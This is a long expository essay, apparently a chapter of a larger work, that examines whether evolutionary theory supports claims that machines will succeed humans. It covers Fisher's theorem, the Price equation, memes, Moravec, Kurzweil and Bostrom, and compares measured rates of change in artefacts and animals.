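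The same arithmetic counts against an inner drive. If a gene keeps mutating in one direction, once in every 100,000 copies per generation, and the mutants leave 1 per cent fewer offspring, selection will keep them at about one in a thousand. Fisher used this kind of reasoning in 1930 to argue that mutation could not steer evolution against selection. A drive could still spread a mutation that had no effect on the number of offspring, but at that rate the mutants would need about 69,000 generations to reach half the population.

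That left the fossils to explain. In *Tempo and Mode in Evolution* (1944) and later books, the American palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson showed that horse evolution, which had seemed to follow a straight line, had branched many times. Some lineages grew larger and others shrank. Horses that took up grazing evolved high-crowned teeth, while their relatives went on eating leaves with low-crowned teeth. The straight line appears when someone traces ancestors back from the one surviving genus, much as Teilhard did with brains. Where a lineage did keep changing in one direction, continued selection could explain it. Huxley had found in the early 1930s that larger deer carry disproportionately large antlers, which helped explain the Irish elk. If large bodies were an advantage, large antlers could come with them.

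Biologists no longer needed an inner drive to explain evolution, and most stopped looking for one, although none of this proved that it didn't exist.

### Teleonomy

Some biologists were now so afraid of sounding like Bergson that they would say a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them. Colin Pittendrigh, who studied biological clocks, thought this was silly. In 1958 he proposed the word "teleonomic" for anything directed towards an end, so that biologists could say what the turtle came ashore to do without implying that the future eggs had caused it to come.

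The zoologist Ernst Mayr took up the word "teleonomic" in 1961 and narrowed it. He called a process teleonomic if a program guides it, usually one written in the genes, as in a migrating bird. The program exists before the behaviour starts, so causes still come before effects. Populations evolve, but a population has no program that specifies what it should become, so Mayr could say that organisms pursue goals and evolution does not.

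The philosopher Samir Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, doubts the program idea because genes respond too much to their surroundings to resemble a fixed set of instructions. Under the main rival definition, which is purely behavioural, a system is goal-directed if it reaches the same endpoint from different starting points and despite disturbances. This makes it hard to exclude a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. It also makes it hard to include a salmon whose home stream has dried up, although the fish is plainly trying to get there. Okasha thinks the most promising repair is to require an inner representation of the endpoint. If that fails too, "goal-directed" may just be a label for things that remind people of themselves. Neither outcome supports the idea that evolution has a goal, since nothing in an evolving population represents the population's future.

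Biologists also talk as if organisms were trying to maximise their fitness. Okasha defends the habit, provided that an organism's traits all serve the same end, as they usually do. But in the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome that destroys all the sperm bearing a Y, which benefits the chromosome at the fly's expense. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening, which makes a sheep more likely to eat the ant and the parasite with it. Asking what the fly or the ant is trying to achieve would lead us to misunderstand these cases.

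### The theorem that fitness rises

So selection does not always make individuals good at reproducing, though it might still do so on average. Harris (2026) sets out the standard argument, which relies only on averages, in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* as background to a model of AI systems.

Suppose type *i* makes up a share pᵢ of a population and leaves wᵢ offspring per head, so mean fitness is w̄ = Σ pᵢwᵢ. Each type has a trait value zᵢ, such as its height, and the population average is z̄. For now, offspring inherit their parent's trait exactly.

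1. In the next generation, type *i* has the share pᵢwᵢ/w̄, which is its own offspring divided by everyone's.
2. The new average of the trait is therefore Σ pᵢwᵢzᵢ/w̄.
3. Subtracting the old average gives the change, Δz̄ = (Σ pᵢwᵢzᵢ − w̄z̄)/w̄.
4. The expression in brackets is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. So Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄.

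If the offspring of type *i* differ from their parents by dᵢ on average, the change has a second part, Σ (pᵢwᵢ/w̄)dᵢ. The two parts make up the Price equation, which the American scientist George Price published in 1970. It is an accounting identity and holds for anything with parents and offspring.

Now let the trait be fitness itself. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, so, if offspring have the same fitness as their parents,

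Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄.

This is a simple form of what Fisher called in 1930 the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Variance cannot be negative, so mean fitness cannot fall.

If a population has equal shares of two types, one with fitness 2 and the other with fitness 1, its mean fitness is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25. By the theorem, mean fitness should rise by 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17. Counting offspring gives the same answer. The fitter type leaves twice as many, so it makes up two thirds of the next generation, and the new mean is 1.67. In the following generation it is 1.8. Even here, selection only spreads the best type already present, so the mean levels off at 2 as the variance falls to zero.

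### A case where selection lowers fitness

The theorem assumed that offspring have the same fitness as their parents. That is often false even when offspring inherit every gene, because a type's fitness can depend on which other organisms are around.

One example is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in the study of cooperation. Individuals meet in random pairs, and the payoff is the number of offspring. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 5.

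In a population of 90 per cent cooperators, a cooperator can expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 offspring, and a defector 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. Mean fitness is 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89. Defectors do better, so their share grows, and everyone in the next generation is more likely to meet a defector. If *x* is the share of cooperators, a defector's advantage is 1 + *x*, which is always positive, so defectors keep spreading. Mean fitness is 1 + 3*x* − *x*², which falls whenever *x* falls.

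| Generation | Cooperators | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.89 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.69 |
| 4 | 48% | 2.21 |
| 6 | 16% | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 1.02 |

Selection has driven mean fitness down from 2.89 almost to 1, without bad luck or harmful mutations. If every payoff were half as large, the shares would change in the same way, but the population would eventually halve every generation until it died out.

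The Price equation shows where the loss comes from. In the first generation, the spread of the fitter types adds 0.11 to mean fitness, as the theorem requires. But the increase in defectors lowers every type's fitness, which reduces the mean by 0.19. Price argued in 1972 that Fisher had meant only the change due to selection, and had counted everything else as deterioration of the environment. Read that way, the theorem is true but does not imply that mean fitness will rise.

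The result depends on the random pairing. Suppose each individual meets its own type with probability *r*, for example because relatives live close together, and otherwise meets someone at random. If *r* is above one half, cooperators do better at every mixture and mean fitness rises. So selection can raise or lower mean fitness, depending on who meets whom. Trees are a familiar example of the harmful case. They put a lot of wood into trunks to avoid each other's shade, but would get the same light if they all stayed short.

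This complicates the succession argument's third premise, that faster change makes systems perform better at whatever decides competition. Defectors do perform better in that sense, but they leave everyone worse off, including themselves. It also complicates Vidal's mountain image, because here the drops change the slope as they run down it.

### Mutation and changing conditions

Mutation can stop mean fitness from rising even when each type's fitness is fixed. In the earlier example of types with fitness 2 and 1, if one in ten of the fitter type's offspring mutates into the other type, the population settles at 80 per cent of the fitter type, with a mean fitness of 1.8. In each generation, selection then raises the mean by about 0.09 and mutation lowers it by the same amount.

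With more mutation, the fittest type can lose altogether. Picture fitness as a hill, with its highest value f at the top, and suppose that mutation scatters offspring around their parents. For a single trait and a bell-shaped hill, Harris gives a formula that reduces to a long-run growth factor of

λ = f × √(2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))),

where ν is the square of the ratio between the width of the scatter and the width of the hill. A narrow hill of height 2, no wider than the scatter, gives λ = 1.24. A hill of height 1.5 that is ten times as wide as the scatter gives 1.43, so the population on the lower hill wins. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

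When conditions change, earlier selection can leave a population worse adapted than it would have been without selection. In the example with equal shares, the type with fitness 2 grew to two thirds of the population. If the two types then swap fitnesses, the mean is 1.33, whereas without selection it would have been 1.5. The type with the highest average fitness can also lose over many years. A type that triples in good years and falls to three tenths of its size in bad ones has an average fitness of 1.65, but it shrinks by a tenth over one good year and one bad year. A type that grows by a tenth every year will replace it.

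### What "no goal" leaves open

Evolution has no goal, but the goals of organisms still affect its course. Animals change which traits will be useful to their descendants when they choose mates, dig burrows or move to new places. People go further and breed dogs for a purpose.

Evolution can lack a goal and still be partly predictable. Image-forming eyes have evolved many times, and fast swimmers are likely to become streamlined, whatever their ancestors looked like. Life might also show a lasting trend towards complexity, for reasons that involve no foresight. The biologist Daniel McShea has since argued that some trends should be called goal-directed, in a sense that requires no mind. A believer can still hold, as Asa Gray did, that God set up the whole process, a claim that population genetics cannot test.

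Biologists no longer infer that something was evolution's purpose because evolution produced it, so they can't assume that what evolution produces will be an improvement. A writer who expects machines to take over therefore has to show how it would happen, based on what machines do and how people and other machines respond. Machines could take over without evolution having a goal. In the prisoner's dilemma, defectors made up almost the entire population within eight generations, although nothing was aiming at that result.

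## Machines as the heirs of biological evolution, 1971–2010

Butler could not say how machines would reproduce without people or improve without engineers. By 1965 the mathematicians John von Neumann and I. J. Good had answered both questions in outline. Over the next few decades, biologists, roboticists and futurists added an account of how one kind of heredity can replace another, and forecast dates for what Butler had proposed as a joke.

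### Machines that build and design machines

In a lecture of September 1948, later published as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann showed how a machine could copy itself by using one description of itself twice. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, explains that one unit reads the description as instructions for building a new machine, and another copies it, without interpreting it, for the new machine to carry. The description therefore does not have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on forever. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in the same two ways.

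According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann thought copying alone was trivial, because crystals do it without becoming more complex. He wanted to know what a machine needs in order to evolve. The machine's description of itself can include an extra part, such as a drill, that plays no role in reproduction. If a copying error changes the instructions for the drill, the offspring gets a different drill and passes it on. Most of these errors do harm, but occasionally one produces a better drill, so a machine can have descendants more capable than itself. This answers Wilford Hall's objection of 1891. It also shows that machines could satisfy premise 1, that technology evolves by natural selection, without people building them. But von Neumann supplied his imaginary machine with ready-made parts, and making the parts is most of the work. He showed that such a machine was possible,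 but didn't argue that it would displace anyone.

Good expected machines to improve through design rather than selection. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built before 2000, but none was. He said it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

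Good's argument supports premises 2 and 3, that machines change faster and that this makes them perform better, without relying on premise 1. But it assumes that the difficulty of the problems doesn't grow faster than the designers' ability. A designer ten times as able may still be stuck if the next step is a hundred times as difficult. Good left open premise 4, displacement, because the machine might remain docile.

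### Memes and universal Darwinism

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the British biologist Richard Dawkins argued that selection acts on replicators, things whose properties affect how often they are copied. He suggested that human culture contains replicators other than genes, which he called memes, such as tunes, catchphrases and ways of making pots. Memes can spread without helping genes. A gene that made people celibate would soon disappear, but the idea of celibacy can last if celibate priests spend their time persuading others.

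Dawkins argued that premise 1 holds for ideas, and stated without measurement that memes evolve much faster than genes. He thought neither genes nor memes were bound to prevail, because people can use foresight to "rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators".

In "Universal Darwinism" (1983), Dawkins argued that if complex, well-adapted life exists on other planets, it must have evolved by the selection of small heritable differences, because no other known process could produce it. Lamarck's theory would fail even if organisms did inherit acquired characteristics, because although exercise thickens a muscle, looking at things doesn't make the lens of an eye clearer. This is a good argument about where complexity first comes from, but it does not imply that everything that varies and gets copied will become complex, or that a newer replicator will displace an older one.

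The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected that people rarely copy ideas the way cells copy genes. Someone who retells a story rebuilds it from a few remembered points and fills in whatever seems sensible. If so, small changes may not last long enough for selection to accumulate them, and the story stays stable because of how people think. Memetics never became an established science, and its main journal stopped publishing in 2005.

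### Genetic takeover

The Scottish chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had meanwhile proposed a way for one hereditary material to replace another. He was trying to explain the origin of life. Cells need elaborate machinery to make DNA and RNA, so it is hard to see how the first organisms could have had either. In *The Life Puzzle* (1971) and *Genetic Takeover* (1982), he suggested that the first genes were patterns of defects in clay crystals, which a crystal might pass on as it grew and broke apart. The Origin of Life's *Genetic Takeover* describes how a second material could then replace the first:

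1. An organism with the old hereditary material makes a new substance because it is useful, for example in holding the organism together.
2. Offspring inherit the new substance, which begins to carry heritable information of its own.
3. The new material takes over more and more of the work.
4. Once it can do all the work, organisms that have lost the old material do just as well or better.

The old material is like the scaffolding that builders need until a stone arch can stand alone. Organisms with both materials benefit at each step from relying more on the new one, and they have no rival to defeat.

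There is little evidence for the clay hypothesis. In 2007 the chemist Bart Kahr and colleagues grew new crystals from pieces of old ones, using an organic salt instead of clay. The new crystals reproduced the old defects but added so many of their own that they could not have worked as genes. But the general idea of a takeover doesn't depend on clay. Most researchers think that RNA carried hereditary information before DNA did, which would also be a takeover.

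### Moravec's robots

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that human culture was the next takeover. He made the case in his book *Mind Children* (1988) and in *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway* (1989). People inherit genes and also information stored in brains, libraries and computers. That information still depends on people to maintain it, though machines do more of the work each year. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, Moravec wrote, "the new genetic takeover will be complete" and human DNA will be "out of a job".

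Moravec argued for premise 2 in *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book. Learning is faster than genetic evolution because an animal doesn't have to grow a new body for each experiment. Language spreads what one individual has learned, and foresight lets people reject a bad idea without trying it. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky gave another reason, that designers can combine separate improvements directly instead of waiting for lucky recombination. According to *Xenology*, a book on extraterrestrial life, he guessed that directed evolution might be as much as a million times faster. More recently, the economist Timothy Waring and the ecologist Zachary Wood have argued that culture has overtaken genes as the main force in human evolution, as Nautilus reported in *Has Culture Overtaken Genes in Human Evolution*. Their claim is about human evolution and gives no reason to think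 that culture could continue without people.

For premise 3, Moravec estimated when computers would match the brain. The retina sends about ten results a second along each of a million nerve fibres. A computer vision program needed at least 100 instructions to produce one such result, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second. The brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec multiplied the retina's figure by 10,000 as a compromise, which gave ten trillion instructions a second for the whole brain. The cost of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years since 1900. At that rate, a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty, or by about 2029.

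The hardware arrived early, with supercomputers doing ten trillion arithmetic operations a second by the early 2000s and graphics cards for home computers doing the same by the late 2010s. But no machine matched the human mind when it reached that speed, because nobody knew how to program or train it to do so. The general-purpose robots that *The Age of Robots* (1993) predicted for factories and some homes between 2000 and 2010 did not arrive on time either. The cheap computing that Moravec was measuring later proved essential to AI, but it wasn't enough by itself.

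Moravec gave much less support for premise 4. He wrote that DNA would lose an "evolutionary race", but the competition he described in detail was between products, with slow-learning robots losing sales to better ones. In *The Age of Robots*, machines take over nearly all economically valuable work, but people keep control of the Earth. They own shares in the robot companies, tax those companies and vote on the laws, which engineers build into the companies' artificial minds. Anyone who wants to become a superintelligence has to give up the vote and move into space.

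This arrangement looks shaky on Moravec's own account. He expected the companies to understand human psychology so well that they could steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers", and voters that easy to steer would have little control. Moravec also gave different impressions of how much choice people have. *Mind Children* forecasts a human race "swept away by the tide of cultural change" but ends by urging people to guide evolution, which assumes they can affect it. He treated the rise of intelligent machines as almost inevitable, but the position of people afterwards as partly a matter of choice.

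The comparison with clay leaves this question open as well. Clay crystals had no way to stop making the substance that replaced them, whereas people can stop building machines or go on supporting themselves after machines have made their work unnecessary. But organisms lose an old hereditary material when keeping it is a net disadvantage. People could disappear in the same way if companies or countries that don't support them outcompete those that do.

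Tim Tyler, in *Memetic Takeover*, points out that a replacement need not descend from what it replaces. The fountain pen is a modified quill, but the typewriter came from other machines. Tyler compares today's combination of people and computers to a horse and cart, half organism and half machine, and concludes that the future belongs to memes. He states the condition that premise 4 requires, that genes and memes compete for limited resources, but his examples don't meet it. Typewriters replaced pens in offices because buyers preferred them, and the change did not displace the buyers.

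The physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin were more cautious. In *Artificial Life* (1990), they forecast that artificial organisms would probably appear within fifty to a hundred years. Their nearest example was the computer virus, which copies itself, stores its own description and uses its host's energy. It did not yet evolve by itself, because random changes to a program almost always break it, so programmers had to write new versions. Farmer and Belin expected artificial organisms to change extremely fast once they could partly control their own reproduction and so pass on deliberate improvements. They argued for premises 1 and 2 but did not infer supremacy. They thought the result could be a disaster or a beautiful creation, and wanted people to start shaping it immediately.

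### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil turned the claim about speed into a law. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, reasons as follows:

1. An evolutionary process uses the methods it has already produced to create the next ones.
2. Its rate of progress therefore grows exponentially.
3. Success attracts more resources, so the rate of exponential growth also grows.
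4. Each particular method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, but a new one then takes over.
5. Biological evolution and technology are both evolutionary processes, and technology continues what biology began.

Kurzweil concluded that progress would become too fast for unaided people to follow, an event he called the Singularity. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* describes the process as "indirection", in which evolution created people, who created technology and now use it to create more technology. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that Kurzweil considers the Singularity inevitable and expects AI to be able to do everything a person can by 2029, with the Singularity following in 2045.

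His best-known estimate is that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He assumes that the rate doubles every decade. If the first decade counts at twice the rate of 2000, the next at four times and so on, the total is 20 + 40 + 80 + … + 10,240, or 20,460 years. Smooth doubling gives about 14,800. Both totals depend almost entirely on the doubling continuing for a hundred years and on a "year of progress" being a meaningful unit.

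The step from 1 to 2 is also less secure than it looks. Let *P* be the level of technology, and suppose it grows at the rate

d*P*/d*t* = *kPᵇ*,

where *k* is a positive constant and *b* expresses how much existing technology helps to produce more, after allowing for problems getting harder. If *b* is 1, growth is exponential and *P* doubles at regular intervals. If *b* is ½, *P* eventually grows roughly as the square of time. Each year still adds more than the last, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. If *b* is 2, *P* becomes infinite at a definite date. Existing technology helps to make new technology in all three cases, so step 1 alone cannot tell us which one we are in. Kurzweil did not expect literally infinite growth, and said that the Singularity would only look like a break to people at our present level.

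He had better evidence for computing. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy in 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Integrated circuits were the fifth technology in the series, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors. This history supports step 4, though four successful replacements don't guarantee that another technology will replace integrated circuits.

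Kurzweil argued mainly for premise 2. He said that evolution increases "order", which he defined as how well information fits a purpose, and he took evolution's purpose to be survival. This definition assumes much of premise 3, but selection doesn't always increase order in this sense, as the prisoner's dilemma showed. He replaced premise 4 with a merger in which people add machine intelligence to their own, while those who remain biological find the machines to be "transcendent servants". But he also wrote that people would lose control of technological progress, and he gave little reason to expect that the machines would keep serving them.

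In *On Technology and Evolution*, the philosopher Mario Radovan (2007) objected that computing power is not intelligence, because real intelligence requires feelings and desires. He also doubted that anyone would produce software complex enough to emulate a human mind. That doubt is now a weaker objection to capable machines in general, since AI systems learn much of what nobody could have programmed. Radovan may be right about feelings, but the succession argument depends only on how well machines perform, and he conceded that they could far exceed people at carrying out tasks.

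### Do the milestones make the curve?

Kurzweil extended his law from computing to all of evolution by listing milestones and noting that the time between them keeps shrinking. The first cells took billions of years, the major steps of the Cambrian explosion (when most of the main animal groups appeared) took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Early inventions such as the wheel took tens of thousands of years, and the World Wide Web took only a few years. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted how long ago each milestone occurred against the time until the next, both on logarithmic scales, and the points fell close to a straight line.

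Critics, including the biologist PZ Myers, replied that the choice of milestones creates the line. If someone lists one event each from a million, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 years ago, the gaps are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000 and 900 years, which gives a straight line whatever the events were. The same line appears whether history sped up or the person making the list knew more about recent events. Plotting alone doesn't produce the line, because milestones spread evenly through time would have roughly equal gaps. The dispute is therefore about why the lists contain fewer events further back.

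There are reasons to doubt Kurzweil's list. He counts the Cambrian explosion, which produced dozens of different body plans, as one event with the same weight as the Web. He also traces human ancestors until people appear, then switches to human inventions. Palaeontologists once made horse evolution look like a straight line in a similar way.

Kurzweil answered that the line also appears in fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopædia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. This is a fair reply to the charge that he picked the events himself, but the people who made those lists also lived in modern times and had much better records of the recent past. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer generally sympathetic to Kurzweil, pointed out in 2006 that the graph would seem to show an imminent singularity whenever it was drawn. The physicist Theodore Modis, who compiled the lists,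 had fitted an S-shaped curve to them in 2002 and expected change to slow down. An S-curve looks exponential at first, so even reliable milestones might not show what comes next.

The criticism holds for the milestones but not for the computing data, which use the same unit throughout. Kurzweil had measurements showing a trend in computing, but his law for evolution as a whole was a conjecture.

### Evolvability and the third replicator

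Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, thought that new ways of changing mattered more than faster change. In *Technology, or the Evolution of Evolution*, on his website The Technium, he describes life as repeatedly increasing its evolvability, its capacity to produce useful new forms. Sexual reproduction increased it by mixing genes, and genes that control other genes increased it by letting small changes have large effects. Minds can learn within one lifetime, and technology lets whole societies learn, through the scientific method or projects such as Wikipedia. On this account, technology continues "a 4-billion-year force that pursues more ways to evolve".

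Selection can increase evolvability when conditions favor it, without a force that has driven it upward for four billion years. In a long-running experiment by the biologist Richard Lenski, three of twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolved much higher mutation rates within 10,000 generations. A gene that causes more mutations can spread because it is inherited along with the occasional helpful one. But most mutations are harmful, and in one of these populations the rate later fell again.

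In *What Technology Wants* (2010), Kelly argued that the broad course of technology is inevitable but that people can choose many of the details. He pointed out that inventors often reach the same idea independently, much as eyes evolved many times. About two dozen people, for example, made incandescent lamps before Thomas Edison. This shows that an invention becomes likely once its ingredients are available. Kelly mostly assumed premise 1 by treating life and technology as one process, and supported premise 2 with examples and Kurzweil's graphs. He did not argue for premise 4, because he saw technology as extending life instead of replacing it.

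The British psychologist Susan Blackmore saw machines more as rivals than as heirs. She had developed Dawkins's idea of memes in *The Meme Machine* (1999), and in talks and articles from 2008 to 2010 she added a third replicator after genes and memes, which was digital information that machines copy, vary and select without human help. She first called these replicators "temes", short for technological memes. Photocopying doesn't qualify, because people decide what to copy. A program that combines old texts into new ones comes much closer if another program chooses which of them to pass on. Blackmore said in 2010 that computers already did the copying, while people still did most of the varying and selecting.

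Her proposal avoids Sperber's objection to memes, because computers copy files exactly. It also gives premise 1 a clear test, and machines now pass more of it than they did in 2010. But a file cannot build the computer that stores it, so machines could dominate in the amount of information they copy and select and still depend on people for chips and electricity. Blackmore thought the third replicator was dangerous because it would consume resources regardless of human welfare, but she did not claim it was certain to destroy us. That danger depends on premise 4, which she supported mainly by analogy with how earlier replicators had used the creatures that carried them.

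### Bostrom and successors without what people value

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, asked in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) whether highly capable successors, if selection produced them, would have anything that people care about. He was writing partly against the comfortable belief that evolution has been good to us so far and will continue to be.

Bostrom imagined minds that run as software and could copy themselves quickly, so selection might change a population far faster than biological evolution does. In one of his scenarios, they keep replacing parts of themselves with more efficient standard modules. Eventually very complex systems do all the work, and none of them is conscious. In his other scenario, the successors may be conscious but have no fun. People spend time on humour, music, sport and friendship partly because evolution made these useful for attracting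 mates and allies. If successors found more efficient ways to prove their worth, those who gave up such pastimes could use the time to earn and copy themselves.

A small difference in growth rates is enough for one type to end up with almost all the wealth. Suppose everyone earns a return of 10 per cent a year. One type reinvests all of it, while the other spends a tenth of it on enjoying life and so grows by 9 per cent. If the first type begins with 1 per cent of all wealth, it has 99 per cent after about a thousand years. For software that doubled every month instead of about every seven years, the same change could take little more than a decade. The second type's wealth also keeps growing throughout, so Bostrom's pessimistic scenarios also depend on a shortage of land, energy or something else.

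In this example, an annual tax of about 0.9 per cent on the hard workers' wealth would remove their advantage. But if only one country imposed the tax, the hard workers could move elsewhere, and countries without it would grow faster. Bostrom therefore argued that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could let companies and individuals compete but change the rewards so that the traits people value no longer put their owners at a disadvantage.

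Bostrom knew this remedy was dangerous, because a bad singleton might be impossible to remove. A singleton would also have to take control before the competitors became too powerful to tax. His claim that nothing else would work is weaker than it sounds, because he defined a singleton so broadly that a treaty would count if every major power obeyed it and could enforce it. He showed that some coordination has to cover everyone who could otherwise gain by staying out.

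Of these writers, Bostrom gave the clearest account of how selection could make premise 4 true, but he did not claim that the outcome was inevitable or even likely. He also separated premise 3 from any idea of improvement. The successors he describes perform better at whatever decides the competition, but in the worst case nobody is left to benefit.

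## Does technology evolve faster than organisms? Measurements from 1983 to 2026

Butler thought it obvious that machines changed faster than animals. Kurzweil measured computers but had no comparable figures for organisms. Testing premise 2, that technology changes faster than organisms do, requires measuring both in the same unit over the same length of time. Biologists have had a suitable unit since 1949, but nobody showed how misleading it can be until 1983, or used it to compare tools with animals systematically until 2012.

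### Darwins and haldanes

The unit is the darwin, which J. B. S. Haldane proposed. A trait evolves at one darwin if it changes by a factor of *e* (about 2.718) in a million years. The rate is

r = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / Δt,

where x₁ and x₂ are the trait's average values at the start and end, and Δt is the time between them in millions of years. The logarithms make this a measure of proportional change, so a tooth that grows from one centimetre to two counts the same as a house that grows from ten metres to twenty. Haldane found that the teeth of fossil horses had become about 4 per cent taller per million years, which is 0.04 darwins.

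A second unit, the haldane, measures change in standard deviations per generation. The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich prefers it in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process* (2001) because natural selection acts from one generation to the next. The choice of unit can change the result. Suppose finches' beaks and cars both become 10 per cent longer over the same ten years. Their rates in darwins are equal. But if the standard deviation is 5 per cent of the average length for beaks and 20 per cent for cars, the beaks have changed by two standard deviations and the cars by only half of one. Haldanes also require a generation length, which is unknown for cars.

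The number of transistors on a computer chip is usually said to double every two years. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) by 0.000002 million years gives a rate of about 347,000 darwins. That is almost nine million times the rate for Haldane's horse teeth, but the comparison unfairly favors the chips.

### Why short intervals look fast

In 1983 Gingerich collected 521 published rates of change in animals' bodies and found that they depended heavily on the interval over which they were measured. The table gives the typical interval and rate (geometric means) for each kind of evidence, with the chip's 347,000 darwins for comparison.

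| Evidence | Typical interval | Typical rate in darwins | Chips are faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection experiments | 4 years | 58,700 | 6 times |
| Animals colonising new places | 170 years | 370 | 940 times |
| Mammals since the last ice age | 8,000 years | 3.7 | 94,000 times |
| Older fossils | 4 million years | 0.08 | 4 million times |

Technology evolves either six times or four million times as fast as animals, depending on the animals chosen. Comparing decades of engineering with millions of years of fossils gives the larger figure.

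Reversals explain much of the pattern. If a drought makes finches' beaks 4 per cent deeper in one year and wet weather undoes the change in the next, the rate of evolution is about 39,000 darwins over the first year but zero over both years. Hunt (2007), in *Rates of Phenotypic Evolution*, lists reversals among the proposed causes, along with an arithmetical one. Because a rate has time in its denominator, plotting rates against time tends to produce a downward slope however the animals evolved.

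*Three modes of evolution?* (2024) reports that rates of change in fossil time series are inversely proportional to the interval measured, so the total change is as large over a hundred years as over a hundred thousand. Over still longer spans, change accumulates like a random walk, growing with the square root of time.

Chips are remarkable because their trend did not reverse. Doubling every two years for fifty years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about 33 million. If 20-gram mice doubled in weight at the same rate over generations, each would weigh about 670 tonnes after fifty years, several times as much as a blue whale.

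But computers also look fastest when measured by their number of transistors. The keys on a laptop are about as far apart as those on an old typewriter, so someone who measured key spacing would conclude that office machines had hardly evolved in a century.

### Arrowheads, songs and finches

The archaeologist Charles Perreault made the first systematic comparison in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012). He compiled 573 rates of change in artefacts, including the length of arrowheads, the thickness of pots and the depth of pit houses, and compared them with 503 rates for animals. The artefact rates, all for simple dimensions, averaged 4,709 darwins, and the animal rates averaged 3,187. The fastest artefact rate, for iron and steel projectile points in Saskatchewan, was about 615,000 darwins, higher than the chip's rate.

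Artefact rates also fell as the interval lengthened, so Perreault fitted a line to each group and compared the two at equal intervals. Over a month, both artefacts and animals typically changed by about 1 per cent. Over a year, artefacts changed by 2.2 per cent and animals by 1.5 per cent. Over a thousand years, the figures were 42 and 6 per cent. Artefacts still changed faster when Perreault measured change per generation, taking a human generation as twenty years.

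This is good evidence for premise 2, though it has weaknesses. Perreault left out laboratory experiments and places that people had disturbed, where animals sometimes evolve fastest. Archaeologists also measure some artefacts, such as clay pipe stems and window glass, because their dimensions changed steadily enough to date a site, so these measurements could overstate how fast artefacts usually changed. But some of the quick changes in animals may be direct responses to food or weather, with no genetic change, which would make biological evolution look too fast over short intervals.

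Perreault's lines also show how unusual chips are. Over fifty years, they give a rate of about 2,100 darwins for a typical artefact and 650 for a typical animal trait. The artefact changes about three times as fast as the animal trait, but the chip changes more than 150 times as fast as the artefact. A few recent technologies account for most of the speed that impresses people, while others barely change. Japanese swordsmiths, for example, followed essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years.

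Ben Lambert and colleagues reached a different conclusion in "The Pace of Modern Culture" (2020). They tracked changes in pop songs, novels, medical papers and cars, and compared them with changes in animal populations that biologists had monitored, such as Darwin's finches. Modern culture changed about as fast as many of the animal populations. Many cultural traits seemed to be under stabilising pressure, perhaps because listeners and readers accept only so much novelty at once.

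The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Lambert and colleagues looked at decades, and over ten years Perreault's lines differ only by a factor of about 2.3. Individual rates often fall three or four times above or below those lines, so a gap that small is easy to miss. The large difference appears over centuries, when artefacts keep changing and animals tend to stop changing or reverse. The studies also measured different traits. A pot can become steadily thinner, but a song's harmonies have no obvious direction in which to keep changing for fifty years.

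Neither study measured improvement. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich agree in *The cultural evolution of technology* that culture produces useful tools much faster than genes could, but they point out that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals without culture. A weaverbird's nest, for example, compares well with many baskets.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

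Engineers have records of improvement, usually in the form of falling costs. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the forecast to every two years. Economists now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a steady percentage each year. The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright had proposed a different rule in 1936, that cost falls by a steady percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles:

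C = C₀x⁻ʷ,

where *x* is cumulative production, C₀ is the cost of the first unit, and *w* expresses how quickly costs fall. If each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20 per cent, *w* is about 0.32.

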